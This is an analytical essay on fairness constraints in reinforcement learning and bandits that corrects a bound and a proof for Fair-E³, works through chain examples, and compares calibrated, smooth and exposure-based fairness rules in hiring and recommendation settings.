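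The original firm has two states and two actions. If it knew that outcomes involve no chance, it could choose its action by coin toss each year until it had tried both actions in both states, which would take 8.5 years on average. It would have been fair throughout, and it could then calculate every Q* exactly. By contrast, the threshold for Fair-E³, again leaving out constants and logarithms, is about 6 × 10¹⁸ trajectories of 44 years each from every state. A practical version would need to stop exploring as soon as it had enough data to rank the actions, as the bandit algorithm FairBandits does using confidence intervals.

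### A logarithm in the exponent

The headline bound contains k^(1/(1−γ)), but the definition of a known state requires k^H trajectories. The horizon time H is longer than the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), by a factor of roughly log(1/(ε(1−γ))). With two actions and ε = 0.1, the two expressions compare as follows:

| γ | 1/(1−γ) | H | 2^(1/(1−γ)) | 2^H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 32 |
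| 0.9 | 10 | 44 | 1,024 | 1.8 × 10¹³ |
| 0.95 | 20 | 104 | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 2.0 × 10³¹ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 688 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10²⁰⁷ |

The bound's notation can omit logarithms that multiply the whole expression, but not a logarithm in the exponent, because that changes the power to which k is raised. The bound in Theorem 6 therefore doesn't follow from the known-state threshold as Jabbari and colleagues define it. In the ten-state example, replacing 1/(1−γ) with H raises the total from 3 × 10²⁸ to about 6 × 10³⁸ steps.

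The correction also changes how the learning time depends on accuracy. Rewriting the factor gives

k^H = (1/(ε(1−γ)))^(log k / log(1/γ))

For two actions, the power of 1/ε in this factor is 6.6 at γ = 0.9 and 69 at γ = 0.99. Halving ε therefore multiplies k^H by about 96 at γ = 0.9 and by about 6 × 10²⁰ at γ = 0.99. The learning time is still polynomial in 1/ε for any fixed γ, but its degree grows with the effective horizon, which the headline bound doesn't show.

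Jabbari and colleagues call the dependence on 1/(1−γ) "tight" because they also prove that every quality-fair algorithm needs time exponential in 1/(1−γ). The correction doesn't change the main point, since some exponential dependence is unavoidable. But the exponents in the two bounds differ by a logarithmic factor. At γ = 0.95, with two actions and ε = 0.01, the exponent is about 16 in the lower bound and about 148 in the upper bound, so the bounds on the number of steps differ by a factor of more than 10³⁹.

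For learning without a fairness rule, the upper and lower bounds in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) match up to logarithmic factors, assuming each action leads to at most two possible next states. The two bounds for quality fairness leave open whether a better algorithm could remove the logarithm from the exponent.

### Implementations and later improvements

Fair-E³ appears to have no published implementation, and no later paper appears to improve its bound. In his 2019 thesis, Jabbari repeats the algorithm, the known-state threshold and the bound unchanged. The thesis uses real data to test its fairness methods for regression and resource allocation, but its chapter on reinforcement learning contains no experiments. It still lists as an open question whether any meaningful fairness rule allows learning in time polynomial in all parameters.

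*Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* gives the closest later result, though for a different fairness rule. Its algorithm is for tasks that restart after a fixed number of steps. With probability as close to 1 as the designer wants, the agent never violates a group-level fairness requirement while learning, and its average loss per attempt shrinks towards zero. The algorithm combines optimism and pessimism about uncertain quantities, whereas Fair-E³ responds to uncertainty by choosing uniformly. The paper also reports encouraging tests of related methods on standard reinforcement learning problems. These results don't carry over to quality fairness, which compares every pair of actions in every state.

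## What does quality fairness still cost when the future matters a great deal?

Fair-E³'s learning time grows exponentially with the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). In Theorem 5 of their published paper, Jabbari and colleagues state that no quality-fair algorithm can avoid such growth. Their proof has a gap, but a different example closes it.

### What Theorem 5 states

With k actions, no quality-fair algorithm can become ε-optimal within a number of steps of order

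k^(c/(1−γ))

where c is any number between 1/2 and 1. The theorem requires δ below 1/4, Δ below 1/8, γ above both 0.9 and c, and ε below (1 − e^(c−1))/16.

A larger c makes the bound stronger but limits it to more accurate learners. With two actions and γ = 0.99, setting c to 0.6 gives about 10¹⁸ steps for any ε below 0.021. Setting c to 0.95 gives about 4 × 10²⁸ steps, but only for ε below 0.003.

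The 2016 draft has a weaker exponent, 1/√(1−γ), though it allows Δ up to 1/4 and ε up to 1/32. For two actions, the bounds compare as follows:

| γ | Draft, 2^(1/√(1−γ)) | Published, with c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 256 |
| 0.95 | 22 | 65,536 |
| 0.99 | 1,024 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

Both bounds rule out a learning time polynomial in 1/(1−γ). Jabbari and colleagues still consider this limit much less severe than the exponential time that exact fairness and choice fairness require, because they treat γ as a constant and expect the effective horizon to be far smaller than the number of states.

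### The gap in the published proof

In the proof, Jabbari and colleagues reuse the chain from the theorems on exact and choice fairness, where the reward is 0.5 in every state except the last, where it is either 0.5 or 1. They set the number of states to ln(1/(2Δ))/(1−γ), rounded up, which is 161 when Δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99.

At this length, if the last state gives a reward of 1, right (R) is better than left (L) by 0.1001 in the first state, just over Δ, and by more in later states. Jabbari and colleagues conclude that a quality-fair agent "should play actions R and L with equal probability".

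This doesn't follow, because an agent that always goes right satisfies quality fairness in both versions. If right is better by more than Δ, the agent must be at least as likely to go right as left, so it may always go right. If the last state gives a reward of 0.5, the two actions are equally good and quality fairness doesn't restrict the choice. An agent that always goes right reaches the end of the 161-state chain in 160 steps.

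An agent that doesn't know the layout can still learn this chain quickly under quality fairness. It can't always go right from the outset, because a quality-fair algorithm has to be fair in every MDP, not just in these two, and in some other MDP that action leads somewhere terrible. But suppose the agent knows that outcomes are deterministic, and it tosses a coin in each state until it has tried both actions there and in the next state to the right. By then it knows that going right loses it no reward, since it can still return to the start from the next state and collects 0.5 on the way. Anything better than 0.5 must also lie further to the right. The agent may therefore always go right in that state from then on.

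With this method, the agent needs at most about 80,000 steps on average to explore all 161 states, compared with the 10¹⁸ or more claimed in the theorem. If the agent also has to allow for chance, it must visit each state more times, but the number of visits grows only polynomially with the effective horizon.

The 2016 draft relies on the same chain. Jabbari's thesis restates the theorem with this chain but gives no proof, so it doesn't close the gap either.

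### A chain that does force uniform play

The proof needs a second version of the chain in which going right is clearly a mistake. The following chain, which appears in neither the paper nor the thesis, has such a version. The moves are the same as before, but the reward is r at the start, 0 in the middle states, and either 0 (the "dead end") or 1 (the "prize") in the last state.

*If the last state is a dead end*, the best plan is to go left every time, which keeps the agent at the start and is worth r/(1−γ). From any other state, the agent first has to spend a step returning, so the value is γr/(1−γ). In every state, left is therefore better than right by

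γ · ( r/(1−γ) − γr/(1−γ) ) = γr

*If the last state has the prize* and the chain is not too long, the best plan is always to go right. The second state is n−2 moves from the end and has the value γⁿ⁻²/(1−γ). The start has the value r + γⁿ⁻¹/(1−γ). In the first state, right is therefore better than left by

γ · ( γⁿ⁻²/(1−γ) − r − γⁿ⁻¹/(1−γ) ) = γ(γⁿ⁻² − r)

and in later states by more.

Suppose both differences exceed Δ. The agent must then make left at least as likely as right in the dead-end version, and right at least as likely as left in the prize version. Until it has seen the last state, its history is the same in both versions, so it must satisfy both requirements by choosing each action with probability 1/2. The only exceptions are runs in which the fairness guarantee fails, which are at most a share δ of the runs in each version. This holds even if the agent knows everything about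 the chain except the last reward.

With Δ = 0.1, r = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the chain can have up to 13 states. Left is then better by 0.18 in the dead-end version, and right is better by 0.102 in the prize version. (With 14 states, the second difference would fall to 0.074.) The agent needs 12 moves to the right in a row, which takes 8,190 steps on average. A more patient agent can face a longer chain:

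| γ | Longest chain (states) | Expected steps to the last state under quality fairness | Steps for a methodical search without a fairness rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13 | 8,190 | 90 |
| 0.95 | 25 | 34 million | 324 |
| 0.98 | 61 | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1,890 |
| 0.99 | 121 | 2.7 × 10³⁶ (about 2¹²¹) | 7,380 |

The agent also fails the near-optimality test while it waits. At γ = 0.99, the states it visits have an average optimal value of about 30, compared with 100 for an optimal policy in the prize version. This shortfall of 70 is well above the 25 allowed at ε = 1/8. The shortfall would still be about 52 if the guarantee failed in a quarter of all runs and the agent did perfectly in those. Even over 2¹⁰⁰ steps, an agent that tosses a fair coin at every step has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the last state.

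The chain is longest when r is just above Δ/γ. At γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.1, it can then have 161 states, as many as in the published proof. In general, its maximum length is about ln(1/(2Δ))/(1−γ), which is at least 1.38/(1−γ) for the values of Δ that Theorem 5 covers. The expected time therefore grows at least as fast as the theorem states, so the theorem's conclusion still holds.

The construction also works for more than two actions. If k−1 of the k actions lead back to the start, the two versions together force the agent to choose all k with equal probability. As in the original chain, the last state must send the agent back to the start with a tiny probability, so that long-run behaviour doesn't depend on where the process begins.

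### Routes that look worse until the end

The two differences have separate effects. The dead-end version stops the agent from favouring right, and the prize version stops it from settling for left. Changing r on the 13-state chain, with γ = 0.9 and Δ = 0.1, shows what happens when only one of them exceeds Δ:

| r | Dead end: left better by | Prize: right better by, in the first state | What the agent may do before it sees the last state |
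|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.192 | always go right, which takes 12 steps |
| 0.20 | 0.180 | 0.102 | only toss a fair coin, which takes 8,190 steps on average |
| 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.057 | stay at the start for ever, or toss a coin, but never favour right |

In the first row, the agent loses so little by trying the route that it is allowed to follow the route to the end. In the last row, it is allowed to give up, in which case it never finds the prize. In the middle row, it is not allowed to do either.

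Tossing a coin also earns little reward in the meantime. The agent spends about half its time at the start and the rest in states that give no reward, so it averages about 0.1 per step. It would earn 0.2 per step by staying at the start, or 1 per step after reaching the prize.

Jabbari describes a firm that can target applicants it understands well or explore a broader class. Exploring may reduce productivity at first but lead to a stronger applicant pool later. If the firm decides once a year and the benefit appears only after 12 consecutive years of exploring, it faces the same problem as the agent on the 13-state chain. Under quality fairness, the firm would take 8,190 years on average to find out whether exploring leads to a stronger pool.

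The delay comes from both the length of the route and the lack of evidence along it. Suppose the agent could tell from the third state whether the prize exists, for example because the first recruits did noticeably better in one version than in the other. It would then need only two moves to the right in a row, which takes six steps on average. After that it could go right every time or stay at the start, whichever was better.

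The more patient an agent is, the more distant a prize can be and still be worth pursuing. At γ = 0.9 and r = 0.2, a prize 17 or more moves from the start isn't worth pursuing, even for an agent that knows it is there. At γ = 0.99, this is true only of prizes 162 or more moves away. A patient agent therefore has to consider many more long routes, and quality fairness may stop it from following them to the end.

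A larger tolerance would remove the delay on this chain. In the first state, the two differences add up to γⁿ⁻¹, which is less than 1, so they can't both exceed Δ if Δ is at least 1/2. At γ = 0.99, a Δ of 1 is only 1 percent of the range of long-term values, yet it would let the agent always go right and reach the end of the 121-state chain in 120 steps. But losses of that size, repeated at every step, could add up to the whole range.

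## Does an agent that obeys these rules treat people fairly?

Exact fairness and its two relaxations can make learning very slow, so it matters how much they protect people. The rules limit how far an agent may favour a worse option over a better one, but they don't prevent other kinds of unfair treatment, including the conditional discrimination that Jabbari and colleagues acknowledge.

### Favouring a group only when it is ahead

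Suppose a firm fills one post a year from group A or group B, and each group has the better applicant in half of the years. An exactly fair firm that knows which applicant is better may choose A whenever A is better and toss a coin whenever B is better. Group A then gets three-quarters of the posts, although the two groups are equally good over the years.

The relaxations allow slightly more. If the difference in long-term value between the two applicants is equally likely to lie anywhere from −1 to 1, a tolerance of 0.2 can raise A's share to 80 percent under either rule. Choice fairness lets the firm choose A with probability 0.6 when B is better, while quality fairness lets it choose A every time B's lead is 0.2 or less.

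A firm that cares about reward has a reason to stop tossing a coin, because it loses about 0.25 in reward on average each year it does so instead of choosing B under exact fairness. But if the firm's choices don't affect who applies next year, the near-optimality test would not detect the coin tosses, because it covers only the states an agent visits.

Jabbari and colleagues accept that their rule is necessary for fairness but not sufficient. One defence of their rule is that a stricter one, requiring the agent to favour the better option, could apply only once the agent had evidence about which option was better. In the first round, with no data, the agent would have to choose A with probability above 1/2 in case A is better and below 1/2 in case B is better, and it cannot do both.

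The principle that similar people should be treated similarly has a comparable weakness. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, imagines a system that advises a college to reject every applicant. The system treats similar people similarly, yet applicants who would have done well can rightly complain.

The merit-based rules handle this case better, as long as "admit nobody" counts as an action with its own long-term value. If a college can admit one of two applicants or neither, and admitting either would be worth more than admitting nobody, exact fairness caps the probability of rejecting both at 1/3. Quality fairness gives the same cap only if the difference in value is more than Δ for both applicants. Even so, the college could keep choosing among the three actions by lottery forever, however good the applicants were.

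### Whose idea of merit?

Under these rules, an option counts as better if it brings the decision-maker more reward. Fleisher objects to this standard in the bandit rule that exact fairness is based on. The objection is that oppression affects who has merit in real societies, so a method that focuses on merit is likely to reproduce the biases it should reduce.

In one of his cases, a university wants students who will graduate, get high grades and find jobs. Racism at the university and among employers makes Black students less likely to do so, and an admissions system learns to prefer white applicants over Black applicants with otherwise identical records. If the reward is student success, exact fairness allows this preference and forbids preferring the Black applicants. Collecting more data would not help, because the system's predictions are already accurate.

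Defenders of the rule have three replies. The first is that the rule never requires the university to favour anyone, so the university may still give both applicants the same chance. The gap in the rule that permits conditional discrimination also permits equal treatment here.

The university can also count long-term effects. If admitting more Black students made it less hostile to later ones, the later students' success would raise the long-term value of admitting Black students now. But the university counts only benefits to its own reward, and discounting shrinks the distant ones. If a change in the job market mainly helped graduates of other universities, this university's Q* would hardly change.

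Finally, the university could change the reward. In another of Fleisher's cases, a university adds points to Black applicants' test scores because the test may be biased and these applicants often have less access to preparation. A designer could build this adjustment into the reward, and the rule would then enforce the adjusted ranking. But it would enforce the original ranking just as well, so the designer has to make the moral judgement before applying the rule. Fleisher makes the same argument about similarity metrics, which depend on a prior judgement about which differences between people are fair to consider.

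In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2019) argues that protecting individuals and protecting groups appear to conflict because people apply fairness measures without stating their assumptions about what a decision is for and where the unfairness comes from. On this view, whether expected reward is a fair standard depends on why one group's expected reward is lower.

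### Merit that the firm measures badly

A firm with an unobjectionable goal may still measure it badly. In their study of recruiting at a Fortune 500 firm, Li and colleagues define an applicant's quality as the likelihood that the firm would hire them. They acknowledge that this measure depends on managers' discretion and may reflect their biases. They could do little to check it against job performance, since only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in their training data had job ratings.

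Another common standard is resemblance to current staff. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million job applications that went through pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. The company trains a model for each position to distinguish at least 50 current employees in that role from random people in its database, so applicants do well if they play the way those employees do.

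Under US guidelines, a selection process has an adverse impact on a group if the group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most-selected group's and the difference is statistically significant. After correcting for the number of tests, Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6 percent of positions, although pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model. The study shows that a screening system can disadvantage a group even when its inputs contain no explicit demographic information, but it doesn't establish whether the choice of employees caused these differences.

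Small errors in the reward can become large errors in long-term value. Suppose a single choice determines which of two groups will hold a job from now on, and managers' ratings understate one group's yearly reward by 0.02. The error in that group's long-term value is 0.02/(1−γ), which is 0.2 at γ = 0.9 and 2 at γ = 0.99.

If the two groups are equally good, exact fairness and choice fairness should protect both from exclusion. With the faulty ratings, both rules let the firm exclude the underrated group completely. Quality fairness doesn't guarantee equally good groups a similar chance even with accurate ratings, so the faulty ratings remove less protection. At γ = 0.9, an agent that obeys it with tolerance Δ on the measured values also obeys it with tolerance Δ + 0.2 on the true values. At γ = 0.99, the tolerance on the true values rises to Δ + 2, and the rule may then protect hardly anyone.

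Some qualities may not fit on a single scale. Fleisher points to choices that stay difficult even when one option improves slightly. A department torn between a gifted teacher and a gifted researcher, for example, might remain torn if one of them had a slightly better reference. Under exact fairness, if the two had equal long-term values, the slightest improvement in one would allow the department to exclude the other. Quality fairness leaves the choice open before and after the improvement, as long as the difference stays within Δ. It still has to rank candidates whose values differ by more than that.

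### Benefits that may never arrive

Long-term value is calculated as if the agent will act optimally later, so it can include benefits that a learning agent never obtains. In the example of the university and the technical college, the firm may reject a university graduate this year because recruiting from the weak college would benefit it later. If the firm goes back to the university the next year, it never gets the benefit for which it rejected the graduate.

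A good reason to keep Q*, despite its unrealistic assumption that the agent will act optimally afterwards, is that it prevents a firm from using its own bad plans as an excuse. If each action were instead valued by what the agent will actually do afterwards, a firm that intended to abandon the college after a year could favour the university, even though the college is worth more to a firm that follows through.

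### People the rules never compare

The rules compare actions that are available in the same state at the same time. When an action stands for a whole group, such as "recruit from the college", the rules don't restrict which of the college's students the firm picks. Finer categories reduce this problem but don't remove it. As Binns observes, even models designed to be fair to individuals generalise across people who share features.

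The rules also don't require equal treatment for people who apply at different times. In the earlier FairBandits example, the firm gives pools A and B equal chances until about round 10,060 and then drops B. Two equally good applicants from pool B could apply a few rounds apart, the first with an even chance that the firm picks their pool and the second with no chance.

Heidari and Krause (2018), in *Preventing Disparate Treatment in Sequential Decision Making*, criticise both the bandit rule and its extension to MDPs for omitting this comparison. They start from US discrimination law, where a rejected applicant from a protected group can build a case by showing that the employer continued to seek people with equal qualifications. Their own rule covers any two people who arrive within K decisions of each other. The predictions or scores that the two receive may differ by at most

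d + c

where d is the distance between the two people on a similarity metric and c is a small allowance.

The algorithm of Heidari and Krause makes a prediction with its best current model, then adjusts that prediction just enough to be consistent with the last K predictions. This delays learning by at most K/c decisions, or 1,000 decisions for K = 100 and c = 0.1. K has to be finite. If predictions had to be consistent with all past ones, an agent that wrongly gave the first applicant a score of 0 could never give an identical applicant a score above c, however much it had learned since.

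In a test on data about violent crime in 1,994 US communities, the method was about as accurate as an unconstrained learner. The unconstrained learner's successive predictions satisfied the rule only if c was above 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the paper's model assumes that the agent learns the correct answer after every decision. A firm doesn't find out how a rejected applicant would have performed, so the small delay in the paper's theorem may not carry over to hiring.

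Consistency over time would add little to what the firm with pools A and B loses by being fair. With K = 100 and c = 0.1, the firm could lower B's probability from 0.5 to 0.4 for 100 rounds, then to 0.3, and so on down to 0. It would choose B about 100 more times than if it had dropped B immediately, and so lose about 10 successful recruits, on top of the 760 or so it had already lost through its earlier caution. The firm would also obey the bandit rule throughout, since it would never favour B over A.

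Comparing people over longer periods is harder. *Individual Fairness in Hindsight* (2018) contrasts a rule that similar people must receive similar treatment whenever they arrive with a rule that compares people only with those who came before them. Suppose that under the second rule nobody could be treated worse than a similar person before them. A firm with one job to fill per round can't raise one pool's chance without lowering another's, so if it began with a lottery, it would have to continue it forever. A lender with enough money could meet such a rule more easily, because it could approve one loan without refusing another. Jabbari and colleagues leave open whether their guarantee could extend across time without a large loss of performance.

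A person may also deal with many decision-makers, each of whom obeys the rules. Bommasani and colleagues found that when people applied to ten positions through pymetrics, the company's models recommended rejecting 4 percent of them for all ten, which is more than chance would produce. They estimate that an applicant would have to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1 percent. If the employers' decisions were independent, 10 applications would be enough.

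The rules also don't apply to the people who act on an algorithm's advice. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) examines firms that require equal numbers of men and women on a shortlist when most applicants are men. The requirement doesn't make the workforce more diverse if the managers who choose from the shortlist judge candidates much as the algorithm does.

Fleisher recommends checking group statistics alongside any rule for individuals, because some biases are visible only in the aggregate. But combining too much data can also hide bias. Across all positions in the pymetrics data, the models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white ones, a ratio of 0.9, which passes the four-fifths test. The adverse impact appeared only when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately.

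### Who pays for exploration?

An agent that is still learning has to try options it knows little about, and this harms someone. In hiring, the person the firm tries out gets an opportunity, and the harm falls on the applicants it passes over. Uniform play mainly harms the strongest applicants, because their chances are no better than anyone else's. Optimism harms applicants from familiar groups, who can lose to someone the firm knows less about.

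Li and colleagues provide the best evidence on how these burdens are distributed in practice. They had records of 88,666 applications from January 2016 to April 2019. They trained their algorithms on the first two years, then replayed the remaining 16 months, updating the algorithms after every 100 applicants. The algorithms could learn only from applicants whom the firm's recruiters had also interviewed. The final version of the study appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2026.

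They did not test a lottery, but we can roughly estimate how one would compare. Black and Hispanic people made up 13 percent of applicants, so they would get about 13 percent of a lottery's interviews. The lottery's yield is less certain, but the recruiters' own yield of 10 percent is a plausible guess. Strict recruiters' picks did no better than lenient recruiters' picks, which suggests that the recruiters were not choosing much better than chance.

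| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share the firm would hire |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Algorithm that only exploits | 4.2% | 32% |
| Optimistic algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |
| Lottery (rough estimate) | 13% | about 10% |

The firm interviewed 2,275 people during the replayed period. On these figures, it would have hired about 610 of the optimistic algorithm's picks and about 230 of the lottery's. A fair learner would eventually replace the lottery with a ranking, but this could take a long time with thousands of closely matched applicants. For this firm, the merit-based rules would probably have led to fewer good hires and fewer interviews for under-represented groups than the optimistic algorithm, at least at first.

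The applicants who lost out under optimism were mostly Asian. The Asian share of interviews fell from 57 to 43 percent, while the white share hardly changed. The algorithm gives a larger bonus to applicants with unusual features, and being Asian was common in this applicant pool.

When Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and gender from the algorithm, the Asian share rose to 63 percent and the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14 percent, with only a small loss in yield. Who loses interviews to optimistic exploration therefore depends heavily on which features the designer includes. An applicant who loses an interview this way has a reasonable complaint, and it would be valid under the merit-based rules.

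The evidence comes from replaying old records, not from a live trial. Li and colleagues found no reports of firms using algorithms that explore in hiring, and the pymetrics models are also conventional classifiers trained on existing employees.

### When the options are not people

In other settings, the people harmed by exploration are the ones the agent experiments on. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) studies services such as news recommendations and driving directions. Users of these services don't compete for a limited number of places, but a user may get a worse article or route so that the service can learn something for later users.

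Under a standard optimistic algorithm, the presence of a majority can provably make a minority worse off. In one example, the minority's total loss over T users grows in proportion to √T when both groups use the service, but stays constant when the minority uses it alone. In a slightly different example, the minority does better with the majority present. No algorithm can always match the better of the two outcomes.

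A simplified example shows how more data can hurt. Suppose 1,000 minority drivers can each take bridge X, where 60 percent of trips go well, or bridge Y, where 50 percent do. Majority drivers can only use X, and 10,000 of them have already done so. Let the optimistic bonus, and also the half-width of a fair learner's confidence intervals, be 1/√N after N trips, and assume that observed averages equal the true rates. The table gives the number of minority drivers who end up on the worse bridge:

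| Learner | Minority alone | After 10,000 majority drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | about 57 | about 83 |
| Fair (equal chances until the intervals separate) | about 400 | about 123 |

The majority's trips remove nearly all of the uncertainty about X, so the optimistic learner explores Y more by sending more minority drivers there. The same data help the fair learner separate the intervals sooner, but it still sends more drivers over the worse bridge than the optimistic learner does in both cases.

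It does so to be fair to bridge Y, which has no claim to fair treatment. Similarly, exact fairness would make a doctor choose between two drugs by coin toss until the evidence was nearly conclusive. Exact fairness and its relaxations protect whatever the actions stand for, so they work as fairness rules only when the actions stand for people or groups.

Raghavan and colleagues prove that if users' features vary enough, a learner can always choose what currently looks best and still come close to the best possible performance. No user then has to receive a worse-looking choice just so the learner can explore, and the harm that a majority can do to a minority almost disappears. The learner's total loss over T users grows no faster than about T^(1/3), which is on the order of 100 for a million users, ignoring constants and logarithms.

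This result assumes that the same relationship between features and reward holds for every option. In hiring, the relationship may differ between groups. Raghavan and colleagues note that an earlier result of this kind allows a separate relationship for each option, but only if the learner starts with substantial data. Firms usually lack such data for groups they have rarely hired.

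## Can a different rule avoid the slow learning and the sharp threshold?

Quality fairness changes abruptly once two values differ by more than Δ, and learning under it can take time exponential in the effective horizon. Jabbari's thesis left open whether any meaningful fairness rule allows learning in time polynomial in every parameter. Some later rules remove the threshold by letting an action's probability rise gradually with its merit. Others allow polynomial-time learning but protect groups instead of individual options, and most permit unfair decisions early on.

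### Chances that reflect how often an option is best

*Calibrated Fairness in Bandits* (Liu, Radanovic and colleagues, 2017) raises two objections to the bandit rule on which exact fairness is based. The rule lets a group that is slightly better on average get every post, even if many individuals in other groups are better than many in that group. It also allows a random choice when one group is far better than another.

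Their answer to the first objection is *smooth fairness*. With probability at least 1−δ, in every round and for every pair of arms i and j,

|π(i) − π(j)| ≤ ε₁ · D(rᵢ, rⱼ) + ε₂

Here π(i) is the probability of choosing arm i, and D measures how far apart the two arms' reward distributions are. Liu and colleagues mostly use total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The constants ε₁ and ε₂ set how strict the rule is. The rule applies the principle of treating similar individuals similarly, and it measures similarity by comparing reward distributions.

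Smooth fairness alone would still let an agent prefer the weaker of two very different arms. Liu and colleagues therefore add *calibrated fairness*, which sets each arm's probability to the chance that it turns out best:

π(i) = P(arm i gives the highest reward this round)

Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1, while another gives 2 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The average rewards are 1.0 and 0.8, so exact fairness allows an agent to choose the first arm every time. Calibrated fairness requires the agent to choose the first arm 60% of the time and the second 40%.

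Calibrated fairness and exact fairness can conflict. For example, one arm might always give a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0.6 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. The second arm gives the higher reward in 60 percent of rounds, so calibrated fairness favours it. Exact fairness forbids favouring it because its average reward is only 0.36.

A learner can't be calibrated before it knows the reward distributions. For rewards of 0 or 1, the algorithm of Liu and colleagues first chooses uniformly until it has tried every arm often enough. It then draws a plausible success rate for each arm, simulates a reward from each rate, and takes the arm with the highest simulated reward. To satisfy smooth fairness with ε₁ = 2, ε₂ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, it may have to try each arm up to 1,660 times before it leaves the uniform phase.

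Smooth fairness then holds in every round, but calibration holds only approximately. The total shortfall from calibrated probabilities over T rounds with k arms is of order (kT)^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. For three arms and a million rounds, that is about 21,000, an average of about two percentage points per round.

### Shares in proportion to merit

Online platforms have a similar problem with musicians and sellers, who earn little if nobody sees their work. An ordinary bandit algorithm soon shows only the album with the highest click rate, even if others are almost as popular. To prevent this, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits*, give each arm a share in proportion to its merit:

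π(i) = f(μᵢ) / ( f(μ₁) + … + f(μₖ) )

where μᵢ is the expected reward of arm i and f is an increasing, positive merit function that the designer chooses. Their algorithm FairX-UCB keeps a confidence interval for each arm. Within those intervals, it looks for the expected rewards at which the proportional policy would earn the most, and it plays that policy.

Suppose the firm in the earlier example estimates a value of 0.6 ± 0.1 for the university and 0.4 ± 0.5 for the college. An ordinary optimistic learner would choose the college every time. With f(μ) = μ, FairX-UCB acts as if the values were 0.7 and 0.9, so it chooses the college with probability 0.56. If the estimates of 0.6 and 0.4 are accurate, the college's fair share is 0.40, so the firm still favours the weaker pool, though much less than under ordinary optimism.

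Wang and colleagues measure such errors by adding up the differences between actual and fair probabilities over all arms and rounds. This *fairness regret* is at most of order (L/m)√(kT), up to logarithms, where L is the steepest slope of f and m is its lowest value. For large T, this bound grows more slowly than Liu and colleagues' (kT)^(2/3). Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to measuring fairness across rounds instead of enforcing a smooth constraint in each round.

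They also prove that a steep slope or a very low minimum merit can each cause high fairness regret. For a million rounds, for example, there is a merit function with L = 1,000 and m = 1 for which every algorithm has an expected fairness regret of at least 15,000 on some problem.

### The three actions again

These rules were designed for bandits, but they can be applied to the actions worth 10.0, 9.9 and 7.0 by treating their long-term values as expected rewards. Calibrated fairness also depends on how much outcomes vary, so the table assumes normal distributions with different standard deviations.

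| Rule | A (10.0) | B (9.9) | C (7.0) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, outcomes never vary | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Calibrated, standard deviation 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.003 | 9.94 |
| Calibrated, standard deviation 3 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 9.61 |
| Exposure, f(μ) = μ | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 9.18 |
| Exposure, f(μ) = e^μ | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 9.88 |
| Exposure, f(μ) = e^(10μ) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 9.97 |

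Smooth fairness gives a range instead of a single answer. With a standard deviation of 1, ε₁ = 2 and ε₂ = 0, it keeps the probabilities of choosing A and B within eight percentage points and puts no limit on C. If outcomes never vary, the distributions of A and B don't overlap, so total variation distance counts them as completely different and the rule doesn't protect B at all. Liu and colleagues note that other distances, such as the Wasserstein distance, would count two close averages as similar.

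The sharp threshold disappears unless outcomes never vary. Suppose the better of two actions is worth 10.0 and the value of the other falls from 9.80 to 9.79. Under quality fairness with Δ = 0.2, this halves the maximum probability of choosing the worse action. Its calibrated share falls only from 44.4 to 44.1 percent when outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. Under exposure with f(μ) = μ, its share falls by less than 0.03 percentage points.

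But each rule needs a judgement that quality fairness leaves out. Under calibrated fairness, C's share rises from 0 to 12 percent as outcomes become more variable, though C's average outcome stays the same. This seems fair if the variation comes from differences between applicants, since some applicants from C are the best available, but it is harder to justify if the variation is luck.

The shares under an exposure rule depend on f. If f is linear, adding 90 to all three values makes the shares almost equal, even though the differences between the values stay the same. A designer who wants only the differences to matter could use an exponential function, but would then have to decide how steep to make it.

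Fairness of exposure also keeps reducing reward after the agent has finished learning. With f(μ) = μ, the agent permanently loses 0.82 reward per choice, whereas an exactly fair agent can eventually choose A every time.

### Gradual rules on the chain

Removing the threshold doesn't make learning faster in an MDP. On the flat chain, left and right are equally good, so a rule that ties an action's probability to its long-term value in every round must give them the same probability. Jabbari and colleagues' proof for exact fairness therefore applies to this rule too. Allowing a small slack such as ε₂ doesn't help, because the agent then has the same limits as under choice fairness.

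A rule that counts total violations instead of forbidding each one would remove this obstacle. A methodical search of the 21-state chain takes 230 steps. Each time the agent takes one of two equally good actions with certainty, it adds 1 to its fairness regret, so the whole search adds at most 230 on the flat chain. Averaged over a million steps, that is negligible, but the rule doesn't protect the people affected by those 230 decisions.

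Proportional shares would also slow down an agent that has nothing left to learn. Suppose an agent knows the prize chain perfectly, with γ = 0.9, and chooses each action with probability proportional to its Q* value. In the first state, moving right is worth 5.61 and moving left 5.55, so it moves right with probability 0.503. It needs about 293,000 steps on average to reach the prize, compared with 20 for an optimal agent. Once there, it leaves with probability 0.36 at each step.

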